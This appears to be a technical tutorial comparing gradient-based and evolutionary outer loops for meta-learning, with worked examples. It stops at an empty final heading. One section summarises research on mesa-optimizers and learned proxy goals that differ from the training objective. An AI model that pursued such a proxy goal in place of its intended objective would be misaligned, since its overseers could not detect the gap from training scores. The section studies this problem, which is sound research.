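# Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and meta-gradients as outer loops on the same meta-learning tasks

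## Inner loops, outer loops and what a matched comparison is

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which one learning process adjusts how a model learns, so that it does better on new tasks of a similar kind. Ordinary training adjusts a model to do better on one task. The inner loop is the learning that one learner does within a single task, a span that researchers also call its lifetime. The outer loop changes the learner between lifetimes, according to how well the inner learning turned out. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that predict changes to their own weights and proposed finding them with evolutionary algorithms. Proposals to use gradient descent for the outer loop followed in 1991.

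Meta-gradient and evolutionary outer loops are both still in use. A meta-gradient is the derivative of the outer score with respect to whatever the outer loop sets. The outer loop computes it by backpropagating through the inner learning steps, then follows it. An evolution strategy scores random perturbations of one parameter vector and moves the vector by their score-weighted average. A genetic algorithm keeps a population, copies the better members with random mutation and discards the rest. Swapping one method for another might change only how much computation it takes to get a good learner, or it might also change what the learner ends up pursuing.

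### A network that learns sine waves

*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) tests all three outer loops on one small problem. (The Baldwin effect is the idea that evolution can favour a capacity to learn and then gradually give learners a better starting point.) Each task is a single sine wave, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π. The learner is a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which takes a position on the horizontal axis and outputs a height. It receives ten points from the wave and takes five gradient steps to reduce its squared error on them. It is then scored on ten other points from the same wave. The learned weights are discarded, and the next lifetime begins from the same starting weights with a different wave. Only the outer loop changes the starting weights, using the average score over 25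 waves at a time.

The task comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which introduced MAML, the best-known method for setting starting weights by meta-gradient. The paper also tested training one network on all the waves and then fine-tuning it on a few points from a new one. This failed because different waves have different outputs at the same position. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) shows the difficulty with a variant in which the phase runs over the full circle. The average of all the waves is then zero everywhere, so joint training learns nothing useful. In the original task, the phase covers only half the circle, and the average is a wave of amplitude about 1.6 (the mean amplitude of 2.55 times 2/π). A network that could not learn within its lifetime could do no better than output that average.

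Starting weights chosen for how the network performs after learning do much better. When all the sample points lay in one half of the range, Finn and colleagues' network still recovered the wave in the other half. The starting weights evidently encoded the fact that the curves are periodic, so the network needed the few points only to identify the particular curve.

### The two-level problem

Write $\theta$ for the meta-parameters, meaning the quantities the outer loop sets, and $\phi$ for the weights that change within a lifetime. For the sine-wave learner the problem is

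$$\min_{\theta}\; F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[L_{\text{out}}\big(\phi_N;\,D^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \phi_0=\theta,\qquad \phi_{k+1}=\phi_k-\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi}L_{\text{in}}\big(\phi_k;\,D^{\text{train}}_{\mathcal{T}}\big),\qquad k=0,\dots,N-1.$$

The second line is the inner loop. It starts from $\theta$ and takes $N$ gradient steps (here five) with learning rate $\alpha$ on the inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$, the squared error on the ten training points $D^{\text{train}}_{\mathcal{T}}$ of task $\mathcal{T}$. The first line is the outer loop. It draws tasks from the distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, measures the outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ of the final weights $\phi_N$ on the ten test points $D^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}$, and looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average, $F(\theta)$. The horizon is the number of inner steps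 whose results count towards $F$. If the score is a reward, the outer loop maximises it instead.

Hospedales and colleagues give a more general version, in which the inner loop minimises its loss completely and $\theta$ can be anything that affects learning. They stress that the levels are asymmetric, because the inner learning depends on $\theta$ but cannot alter it. The formula does not specify how to search for $\theta$, so it makes sense to compare a meta-gradient, an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm as ways to lower the same $F$.

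### What an outer loop can set

Starting weights are only one choice of $\theta$. The choice determines whether we can look up the inner learner's goal or have to infer it from its behavior.

| What the outer loop sets | What happens within a lifetime | How to find the inner goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | Gradient descent on a loss that the experimenter wrote | Read the loss; infer from behaviour what the trained network pursues |
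| Learning rate | The same, at a different speed | As for starting weights |
| Update rule | A learned function turns losses and gradients into weight changes | Infer it from where the rule takes the weights |
| Reward function | Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | Read the reward for any situation and action |
| Recurrent network | Activations change with experience while weights stay fixed | Infer it from behaviour |

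For the sine-wave network there is little to infer, because the experimenter wrote the squared error and the outer loop cannot change it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the outer loop can change more. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes outer loops that create an extra reward as a function of the agent's situation and action. Anyone can evaluate this function and compare it with the outer score. Some reinforcement learners also have a discount factor, a number that fixes how much later rewards count against immediate ones. When the outer loop sets this number, it is just as easy to read.

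A learned reward still needs careful interpretation. It may differ from the outer score only because that score arrives rarely and the agent needs hints about where to explore, which is the usual reason for adding a learned reward. The trained policy could also learn to pursue something different from both the learned reward and the outer score, so its behaviour is still worth checking.

RL² is at the other extreme, where the whole inner loop is a recurrent network. The network takes in observations, actions and rewards, and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. The outer loop trains the weights on total reward over the lifetime. The weights are then fixed, and any learning happens in the hidden state, without an inner loss to inspect.

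### Inner goals and proxies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between the objective a system was trained on, called the base objective, and the objective it learned. When training produces a model that itself searches for options scoring high on some internal criterion, the paper calls the model a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. In the paper's formula, training selects parameters by the quality of the resulting behaviour, so the mesa-objective affects the selection only through that behaviour.

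Inner goal is a looser term than mesa-objective. It means what the inner learner pursues, as shown by its learned reward, its discount factor or its choices when different goals favor different actions. A learner can have an inner goal without running an internal search. The difference matters for the sine-wave case, which Hubinger and colleagues would class as meta-optimization, where a designed outer loop tunes a designed learner. They set meta-optimization aside and regard RL² and its relatives as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

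A proxy is something that correlated with the outer score in training and that the learner pursues instead of that score. Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to either, because seeking doors and seeking red things earned the same reward in training. In another of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. If the score counts only whether the lamp is lit, an agent that maximises presses and an agent that maximises light act identically.

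If two inner goals produce the same behaviour on every training task, they earn the same score, so no outer loop can use the score to choose between them. Any difference between the goals produced by a meta-gradient and a genetic algorithm would then have to come from how each searches the space of possible learners. That difference would show only in tests where the goals lead to different behaviour, so two outer loops that reach equal scores may still have produced learners with different goals. Hubinger and colleagues class both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search, which improves a learner by small changes and can miss a good one surrounded by bad ones. That is some reason to expect similar results from both, but their argument is theoretical and they ran no experiment on it.

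The choice of outer optimizer came to matter because of an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection, acting as an outer loop, favoured organisms that passed on their genes and produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Yet people mostly do not pursue genetic fitness. They care about food, company and comfort, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof", but warn that it would not survive close scrutiny. Others have relied on it more heavily. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes and rejects the argument that evolution built a human learning process much faster than itself and that gradient descent will do the same inside AI systems. Critics of the analogy reply that gradient descent is not natural selection. Meta-learning allows a partial test of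 that reply, because an experimenter can run both a gradient search and an evolutionary search over the same learner.

### Five things to hold fixed

Even loose comparisons of meta-learning methods are scarce. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a "severe lack of comparison" between methods, then ran their own comparison, which included evolution and language models that propose code. A matched comparison is stricter because it changes the outer optimizer and holds five other things fixed.

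- The inner learner, including which of its properties the outer loop may set. Otherwise one method gets credit for having more to adjust. *Meta-SGD* (2017) shows how large this effect can be with a gradient in the outer loop on both sides: on sine waves, with one inner step each, a method that set the learning rate and update direction as well as the starting weights beat MAML by a wide margin in every case.
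- The tasks. Otherwise the two learners absorb different background knowledge. Beck and colleagues hold that the task distribution determines what bias a learner acquires, and the algorithm only how well it acquires it. Widening the phase of the sine waves from half a circle to a full one is enough to turn the best fixed guess from a wave into a flat line.
- The score. Otherwise the two searches want different learners. Error at the end of the lifetime rewards a good final fit, while error summed over every step also rewards speed. In reinforcement learning, an agent whose first episodes do not count can afford to explore more riskily than one whose every step counts.
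- The horizon. Otherwise short-sightedness can pass for an effect of the optimizer. Memory limits often force meta-gradient methods to truncate, that is, to look at only a short window of inner steps, and performance at the end of that window is a biased guide to performance at the end of the lifetime. *Reevaluating Meta-Learning Optimization Algorithms Through Contextual Self-Modulation* (2024) tried 1, 5 and 100 inner steps on sine waves, and its own method did best with 100, whatever the number of training waves.
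- The budget of data and compute. Otherwise the better result may just be the one that cost more. Evolution strategies typically need many more runs of the inner loop than gradient methods do.

The sine-wave experiment of Fernando and colleagues meets some of these conditions better than others. It used the same network and distribution of waves as the MAML paper. But to compare how fast trained networks fit a new wave, it used the MAML curve from Finn and colleagues. The horizons differed, because their network had been trained with one inner step and the evolved networks with five.

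It is harder to judge whether the budgets matched. Every member of a generation used the same 25 waves, so after equal numbers of outer updates the evolutionary methods and MAML had used equal amounts of data, but very different amounts of computation. With a population of 100, one generation of the genetic algorithm took 100 × 25 × 5 = 12,500 inner gradient steps, and one update of the evolution strategy, with a population of 25, took 3,125. A meta-gradient update on 25 waves with five inner steps needs 125, plus backpropagation through them. Equalising the inner steps instead would give the meta-gradient method about a hundred updates for each generation of the genetic algorithm and, with fresh waves at every update, about a hundred times the data. An experimenter has to choose whether to equalise data or inner steps, or report the results both ways.

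## How meta-gradients, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms update the same learner

The sine-wave network has 1,761 weights and biases, too many to follow by hand, but a learner with a single weight is enough to show what each outer optimizer does. Its inner loss is $L(\phi)=\tfrac12\phi^2$. The gradient of this loss is $\phi$ itself, and the best weight is zero. The weight starts at 1 and takes two gradient steps. The outer loop sets only the learning rate, written $\eta$ here (the sine-wave problem held it fixed and called it $\alpha$), which starts at 0.5. The outer loss is the inner loss after the second step:

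$$\phi_1=1-0.5\times1=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=0.5-0.5\times0.5=0.25,\qquad F=\tfrac12\times0.25^2=0.03125.$$

For any learning rate, $\phi_2=(1-\eta)^2$ and $F(\eta)=\tfrac12(1-\eta)^4$, so a larger $\eta$ is better, up to $\eta=1$. The outer optimizers are not given this formula, but we can use it to check their results. Those that produce a gradient will use an outer step size of 0.4.

### Backpropagating through every inner step

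The full meta-gradient requires the derivatives of every inner step. Each step turns old weights into new ones, so a change to the meta-parameters $\theta$ can affect the final weights directly, at the last step, or indirectly, by altering an earlier step whose effect then passes through all the later ones. The chain rule adds up these routes. In the form that Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, give, adapted to the symbols used here, the meta-gradient for one task is

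$$\nabla_\theta F=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_N)\;A_N A_{N-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\;B_k .$$

$B_k$ is the effect of $\theta$ on the weights at step $k$ with the previous weights held fixed. $A_k$ is the effect of the previous weights on the weights at step $k$. For gradient descent, $A_k=I-\eta\,\nabla^2L_{\text{in}}(\phi_{k-1})$, which contains second derivatives of the inner loss because each inner step includes a gradient and the outer loop differentiates it again.

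In the example the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so each $A_k$ is $1-0.5=0.5$. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

1. The derivative of the outer loss at the final weight is $\phi_2=0.25$.
2. At the second step, the direct effect of $\eta$ is $B_2=-\phi_1=-0.5$. This contributes $0.25\times(-0.5)=-0.125$.
3. Passing back through the second step turns 0.25 into $0.25\times0.5=0.125$.
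4. At the first step, the direct effect is $B_1=-\phi_0=-1$. This contributes $0.125\times(-1)=-0.125$.
5. The sum is $-0.25$.

The formula agrees, since $F'(\eta)=-2(1-\eta)^3=-0.25$ at $\eta=0.5$. The outer loop moves against the gradient, from 0.5 to $0.5+0.4\times0.25=0.6$.

The main drawback of the backward pass is memory use, because it needs the weights from every inner step. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes a forward method that avoids this. It updates the derivative of the current weights with respect to $\eta$ during learning and stores nothing from earlier steps. In the example, this derivative is $-1$ after the first step and $0.5\times(-1)-0.5=-1$ after the second, and multiplying by 0.25 gives $-0.25$ again. The forward method is a good choice when there are only a few meta-parameters. If the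 outer loop sets all 1,761 starting values of the sine-wave network, the derivative becomes a matrix of about 3.1 million numbers, and computing it takes about 1,761 times as long as the backward method.

Checkpointing also saves memory by storing the weights only at intervals and recomputing the rest, which roughly doubles the computing time. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) runs training backwards exactly, storing only the information that rounding would lose, and cuts memory by a factor of 200 in one common setting. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) changes the order of differentiation to avoid storing the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. In tests on language models, this cut the memory for intermediate results by about 75% in most configurations and by more than 90%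 at best. However, these tests used only two to eight inner steps, and the memory for the stored weights still grows with the number of steps.

Another shortcut is to drop the second derivatives. Finn and colleagues tried this on MiniImagenet, a benchmark where a network learns to classify images from a few examples. Dropping them made the computation about a third faster, and accuracy with one example per class was 48.1%, compared with 48.7% when they were kept. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are locally almost linear, which would make the second derivatives small. The second derivatives are not small in the one-weight example. Dropping them sets each $A_k$ to 1, and the estimate becomes $0.25\times(-0.5)+0.25\times(-1)=-0.375$, which has the right sign but is 50% too large in magnitude.

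In reinforcement learning, an agent's weights determine its actions, and therefore the data it learns from next, so the derivative needs an extra term for the effect of earlier weights on the data. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, note that the original MAML derivation and most later meta-gradient algorithms leave this term out, which biases the estimate. Including it removes the bias but can add a lot of noise. Methods that only score complete lifetimes do not need the term, because the score already reflects the data the agent collected.

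### Stopping the backward pass early

Truncation keeps only the last $K$ terms of the sum. With $K=1$, the calculation in the example stops after item 2 and returns $-0.125$, half the true value, so the outer loop moves $\eta$ to 0.55 instead of 0.6. The calculation stores one earlier weight instead of two, and for a lifetime of $N$ steps, truncation reduces the number of stored weights by a factor of $N/K$. The one-step version also avoids second derivatives because it doesn't use any $A_k$. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) calls it Jacobian-free backpropagation, because matrices like $A_k$ are usually called Jacobians.

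Truncation here only shortens the outer step when there is one meta-parameter, but it can change the step's direction when there are more. If the outer loop sets a separate learning rate for each of the two inner steps, the full meta-gradient is $(-0.125,-0.125)$, while the one-step version is $(0,-0.125)$ and leaves the first learning rate unchanged. The starting weights enter the sum only through its first term, $B_0$, so any truncation that drops that term makes their gradient zero.

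Shaban and colleagues showed when truncation is safe. If the inner loss curves upwards everywhere by at least $c>0$, and the inner learning rate $\eta$ is small enough for stable descent, then

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{(1-\eta c)^K}{\eta c}\;\big\|\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_N)\big\|\;M ,$$

where $M$ is the largest direct effect $\|B_k\|$ among the dropped steps. The bound shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. In the example it allows an error of $\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times0.25\times1=0.25$, and the actual error is 0.125. In their experiments, backpropagating through a few steps often did about as well as the full calculation, in half the time.

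The bound is on the absolute error, but the true gradient may also be tiny. If the one-weight learner takes $N$ steps, every step contributes the same amount, $-(1-\eta)^{2N-1}$, to the gradient. A one-step window therefore recovers only $1/N$ of the gradient, or 1% for a lifetime of 100 steps. The bound still holds because the whole gradient is tiny. The theorem may not apply to neural networks at all, because their loss surfaces do not curve upwards everywhere.

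Besides saving memory, truncation shortens the products of $A_k$ in the sum, which can shrink toward zero or grow without limit when they are long. If $\eta$ were 3, each $A_k$ would be $-2$, and a product of 50 of them would be about $10^{15}$. Goldie and colleagues give exploding and vanishing gradients as the usual reason for truncating.

### Scoring random perturbations

An evolution strategy needs only the outer score. It treats the whole inner loop as a box that takes in meta-parameters and returns a number. The standard modern version comes from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to train game-playing and robot-control networks directly, without an inner loop. It replaces $F$ with a blurred version, the average of $F$ over random Gaussian perturbations of $\theta$:

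$$\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big],\qquad
\nabla\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The smoothing radius $\sigma$ sets the typical size of a perturbation. The formula on the right gives the gradient of the blurred score without differentiating $F$. To estimate this gradient, the algorithm draws $n$ perturbations, runs the inner loop for each, multiplies each perturbation by its score, averages the results and divides by $\sigma$. It then moves $\theta$ and draws new perturbations around the new point.

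A single perturbation can mislead. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the inner loop runs at $\eta=0.6$ and ends with a loss of $\tfrac12\times0.4^4=0.0128$. The estimate is $0.0128/0.1=+0.128$, which has the wrong sign, because one score on its own carries no information about whether the change helped. Mirrored pairs fix this by scoring each perturbation together with its opposite:

$$\nabla\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\theta-\sigma\epsilon)\big)\,\epsilon\big].$$

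The mirror image of 0.6 is 0.4, where the final loss is $\tfrac12\times0.6^4=0.0648$. The pair gives

$$\frac{0.0128-0.0648}{2\times0.1}=-0.26 ,$$

and the outer loop moves $\eta$ to 0.604. The answer differs slightly from $-0.25$ because the pair measures the average slope between 0.4 and 0.6, and the curve is not straight. It also depends on the draw. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the same formula gives about $-0.06$, and with $\epsilon=2$ it gives $-1.16$. Averaged over many draws it settles at $-0.28$, the slope of the blurred score.

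Many versions, including the one Salimans and colleagues used, also replace the scores with their ranks so that a few extreme results cannot dominate the update. In the example, a ranked pair would produce the same step whether the two losses differed by 0.052 or by 52.

For meta-learning, $F$ includes the learner's complete lifetime. Song, Gao and colleagues (2019) did this for MAML in reinforcement learning in *ES-MAML*. Their algorithm perturbs the starting weights, lets each perturbed learner adapt to a task, and scores the adapted learner. It needs no second derivatives, and the inner learning does not have to be differentiable. One inner loop they suggest is hill climbing, where the learner tries random changes and keeps the best.

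Memory does not grow with the length of the lifetime, because the inner loop can overwrite its old weights. But as *Celo2* (2026), a paper on learned optimizers, points out, every perturbation needs a complete training run before the outer loop can update (a variant called Persistent Evolution Strategies avoids this by updating during the run). The number of outer steps can also grow in proportion to the number of meta-parameters, although Salimans and colleagues argue that it depends on the difficulty of the problem, not the size of the network. The runs are easy to do in parallel, and Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 workers at once. The workers share random seeds in advance, so each can reconstruct the others' perturbations and only has to send its score, a single number.

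### Selecting and mutating a population

A genetic algorithm needs less information still, since all it takes from the scores is which members did better. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, describe a very simple version, which they also used without an inner loop:

1. Score every member of the population.
2. Keep the best few as parents. (This is truncation selection, which has nothing to do with truncated backpropagation.)
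3. Choose a parent at random, copy it and add Gaussian noise to every parameter. Repeat until the next generation is one short of full.
4. Fill the last place with an unchanged copy of the best member.

The last rule protects a good solution from bad mutations. The scores are noisy, so a member could come first by luck. Such and colleagues therefore retest the top ten on 30 more episodes each before choosing the one to preserve.

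Suppose the population in the example consists of two learning rates, 0.4 and 0.6. Their losses are 0.0648 and 0.0128, so the algorithm keeps 0.6 and replaces 0.4 with a mutated copy of 0.6, perhaps 0.63. Only the order of the losses matters, so a loss of 6.48 or 0.0129 for the first learner would have led to the same next generation.

Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which combines parameters from two parents and so needs at least two meta-parameters. If the starting weight also varies, one parent might have a starting weight of 1 and $\eta=0.6$ (loss 0.0128), and another a starting weight of 0.5 and $\eta=0.4$ (loss 0.0162). A child with the second parent's starting weight and the first parent's learning rate has a loss of 0.0032, lower than either parent's. In a neural network, though, a weight is useful only in combination with others, so a mixture of two good parents may be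 a poor network. Such and colleagues left crossover out for simplicity.

Storing a population of large networks in full would take a lot of memory, so Such and colleagues store each member as the list of random seeds that produced it. For a network with four million parameters, this list takes a few thousand bytes.

### Discarding or inheriting the learned weights

An outer loop that copies learners has to copy either their starting weights or their learned weights. Under Baldwinian inheritance, offspring receive the parent's starting weights and learning rate, but not what the parent learned. Under Lamarckian inheritance, offspring start from the parent's learned weights. The name comes from the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. In the example, the winning learner began at 1 and finished at $0.4^2=0.16$, so its offspring starts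 at 1 under Baldwinian inheritance and at 0.16 under Lamarckian inheritance.

Inheriting trained weights changes how much the outer score depends on the learning rate. For a learner that starts at $\phi_0$, the outer loss is $\tfrac12\phi_0^2(1-\eta)^4$. Starting at 0.16 instead of 1 makes the differences between learning rates about 39 times smaller, and they keep shrinking as the inherited weights improve. If the scores are noisy, selection for a good learning rate soon fades. Baldwinian inheritance maintains this selection because every generation has to learn the task again.

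Fernando and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to compare Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance on a simulated running cheetah. Each lifetime had ten episodes. The Baldwinian learner returned to its inherited weights before every episode, while the Lamarckian learner carried its weights through all ten and passed them on. When the target speed rose a little with each episode, Lamarckian inheritance did better because the weights from one episode were a good starting point for the next. When the required direction alternated between forwards and backwards, the Lamarckian learners got stuck running backwards, while the Baldwinian learners learned to run both ways.

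In the direction task, the two schemes also produced very different learners. Baldwinian learning rates rose to between 0.005 and 0.01, while Lamarckian ones fell to 0.00001. The discount factor went to opposite ends of its permitted range, 0.92 under Baldwinian inheritance and 0.9999 under Lamarckian. By a common rule of thumb, an agent with a discount factor of 0.92 takes into account about the next dozen steps, and one with 0.9999 about the next 10,000, which is longer than the 3,000-step episodes. The inner goals therefore differed, although the genetic algorithm and the outer score were the same. There were only two runs of each main type, and a low discount factor may have been selected only because it makes learning faster and less noisy. Even so, a comparison between a genetic algorithm and a meta-gradient has to match the inheritance rule as well, because that rule alone could make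 the goals differ.

### Population based training

Population based training is close to Lamarckian evolution. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced it to tune settings such as the learning rate during a single training run. Several learners train in parallel by gradient descent. At intervals, a learner that is doing badly copies both the weights and the settings of a better one, then randomly changes only the settings. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used a version in which the worst 20% of learners copy from the best 20%.

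In the example, suppose two learners start at weight 1 with learning rates 0.4 and 0.6. After one inner step, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and their losses are 0.18 and 0.08. The first learner has the higher loss, so it copies the second's weight and learning rate, then changes the rate to, say, 0.7. After the second step its weight is $0.4\times0.3=0.12$, against 0.16 for the second learner. The result is a trained weight and the learning-rate schedule that produced it, 0.6 followed by 0.7.

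Population based training needs only one training run per member, whereas the other methods need new lifetimes for every outer update. But it selects members by their results over a short interval, which is a form of truncation even without backpropagation. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) shows that population based training starts lowering the learning rate at once because this usually brings an immediate improvement, whereas good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of the run. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes the same problem and addresses it with subpopulations that evolve at different speeds.

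Selection also acts on the learned weights, so population based training can select a learner for its current behaviour. A meta-gradient for the learning rate can affect behaviour only by changing how the learner learns.

### The same learner on a rugged outer score

All the methods favour a larger learning rate in the example, for different prices.

| Outer optimizer | What it uses | Result in the example | Inner weights in memory | Inner-loop runs per update |
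| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full meta-gradient | Derivatives of all $N$ steps | Gradient −0.25, $\eta$ = 0.6 | All $N$ steps | One per task, plus a backward pass |
| Truncated meta-gradient | Derivatives of the last $K$ steps | Gradient −0.125, $\eta$ = 0.55 | Last $K$ steps | One per task, plus a shorter backward pass |
| Evolution strategy | Scores, or their ranks | Gradient −0.26, $\eta$ = 0.604 | Current step | Two per mirrored pair and task |
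| Genetic algorithm | Order of the scores | Keeps $\eta$ = 0.6 | Current step | One per member and task |
| Population based training | Order of the scores so far | $\eta$ = 0.6, then 0.7 | Current step of every member | Part of one run per member |

The methods agree because the outer loss is smooth. Vuorio and colleagues note that with many inner steps it becomes rugged, so a tiny change in a meta-parameter can move it up or down. Adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(1000(\eta-0.5))$ to the outer loss imitates this. The ripple is never higher than 0.001, but its slope at $\eta=0.5$ is $+1$, so the full meta-gradient becomes $+0.75$ and the truncated one $+0.875$. Both now wrongly lower the learning rate. In a real learner the ripples come from the long chain of inner steps, so a short window would avoid some of them. The evolution strategy's mirrored pair at 0.4 and 0.6 gives about $-0.265$, almost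 the same as before, and the genetic algorithm still keeps 0.6.

The methods also differ when the outer score is piecewise constant. If the score recorded only whether the final loss was below 0.05, its derivative would be zero almost everywhere, so a meta-gradient method could not update $\eta$. An evolution strategy or a genetic algorithm could still use the difference in score between the learner with $\eta=0.6$, which would pass, and the one with 0.4, which would fail.

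The evolutionary methods work despite the ripple only because their perturbations are much wider than it is. With a perturbation of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the mirrored pair gives about $+0.75$, the same wrong answer as the full meta-gradient. A genetic algorithm choosing between 0.5 and 0.501 also wrongly keeps 0.5. On this score, the size of the perturbation matters more than whether the outer loop follows a gradient or selects from a population.

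## Where evolution strategies match the gradient and where they do not

On the rippled score of the one-weight learner, the evolution strategy moved in the right direction with perturbations of 0.1 and in the wrong direction with perturbations of 0.0001. In both cases it followed the gradient of the blurred score $\tilde F_\sigma$. The smoothing radius $\sigma$ determines how far that gradient is from the gradient of $F$.

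### The gradient of a blurred score

Write $z=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ for the perturbed meta-parameters. They have a Gaussian density $p(z;\theta)$ with its centre at $\theta$, so the blurred score is

$$\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\int F(z)\,p(z;\theta)\,dz .$$

Here $\theta$ appears only in the density, so we can take the derivative without differentiating $F$. For a Gaussian, $\nabla_\theta\, p=p\,(z-\theta)/\sigma^2=p\,\epsilon/\sigma$, and therefore

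$$\nabla\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\int F(z)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,p(z;\theta)\,dz=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The evolution strategy averages $F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon/\sigma$ over random draws, which gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient for any number of draws. The estimate remains unbiased even if $F$ has jumps or flat stretches, and even if the scores are noisy, as long as the noise averages to zero for every perturbation. Replacing scores with ranks makes the estimate biased, because each rank depends on the other scores in the batch.

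If $F$ is smooth, we can expand $F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)$ in powers of $\sigma$, multiply by $\epsilon/\sigma$ and average. The constant and quadratic terms cancel, because each $\epsilon$ is as likely as its opposite. The linear term gives the ordinary gradient and the cubic term gives the leading error:

$$\nabla\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\nabla F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\big(\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2F(\theta)\big)+O(\sigma^4).$$

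The trace is the sum of the score's curvatures along all the parameter axes. For the one-weight learner at $\eta=0.5$, the third derivative is $-6$, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the correction is $0.005\times(-6)=-0.03$. Adding it to the true gradient of $-0.25$ gives $-0.28$, the value the mirrored pairs settled on. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the correction to a quarter.

A gradient estimate can be closer to the true gradient and still be less useful. Blurring multiplies a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. The ripple has $\omega=1000$, so $\sigma=0.1$ erases it, $\sigma=0.001$ leaves 61% of it, and $\sigma=0.0001$ leaves 99.5% of it and of its misleading slope. On the pass-or-fail score, the slope of the blurred pass rate at $\eta=0.5$ is about 3.3 with $\sigma=0.1$ but about $10^{-7}$ with $\sigma=0.01$, so an evolution strategy with a small $\sigma$ is no more useful there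 than backpropagation.

### The cost of more parameters

Each mirrored pair measures the slope along one random direction. With $n$ pairs, $P$ parameters and a narrow $\sigma$, the estimate is the average of $(\nabla F\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon$. Its mean is the gradient, but every pair also adds noise in all the other directions. The expected squared length of this noise is $(P+1)/n$ times that of the gradient, so the correlation between the estimate and the gradient is about

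$$\rho\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+P}} .$$

The number of pairs must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, $P$, to keep the correlation fixed. A correlation of 20% takes about $P/24$ pairs, which is 73 for the sine-wave network and 136,000 for a network with 3.3 million parameters. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass for either network.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this correlation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier with 3,274,634 weights using an evolution strategy with $\sigma=0.002$ and no inner loop. At each update they also computed the ordinary gradient on the same 50 images. The correlation averaged 3.9% with 10,000 perturbations and reached 20% with about 274,000. The formula gives the same two correlations for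 5,000 and 137,000 mirrored pairs.

Even a correlation of 3.9% was enough for the network to learn. After 2,000 updates its accuracy was 96.99%, against 98.69% for a network trained with ordinary gradients. Ordinary gradients are noisy too, since those from two different batches of 50 images correlated at only 39%.

To test whether noise explained the whole gap, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the ordinary gradient until its correlation with the original matched that of the evolution strategy. The two accuracy curves were almost identical, including small dips caused by the batches of images. The noisy gradient took much less computation than the evolution strategy, so they used it to predict the results of longer training. After 40,000 updates, it reached 98.39% accuracy with a correlation of 4% and 98.99% with 20%, compared with 99.11% for the ordinary gradient.

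Much of the noise probably points in directions that barely affect the score. This would also fit Salimans and colleagues' argument that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. But the noise still moves the weights, and in large language models this movement can appear as random drift.

The close match depends on a small $\sigma$ and on a score that is deterministic once the images are chosen. Zhang and colleagues warn that results on MNIST may not carry over to other problems, and that noisy reinforcement learning would probably need a larger $\sigma$. Meta-learning scores are usually noisy too, because they depend on which tasks the outer loop draws.

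### Mutation and selection as gradient descent

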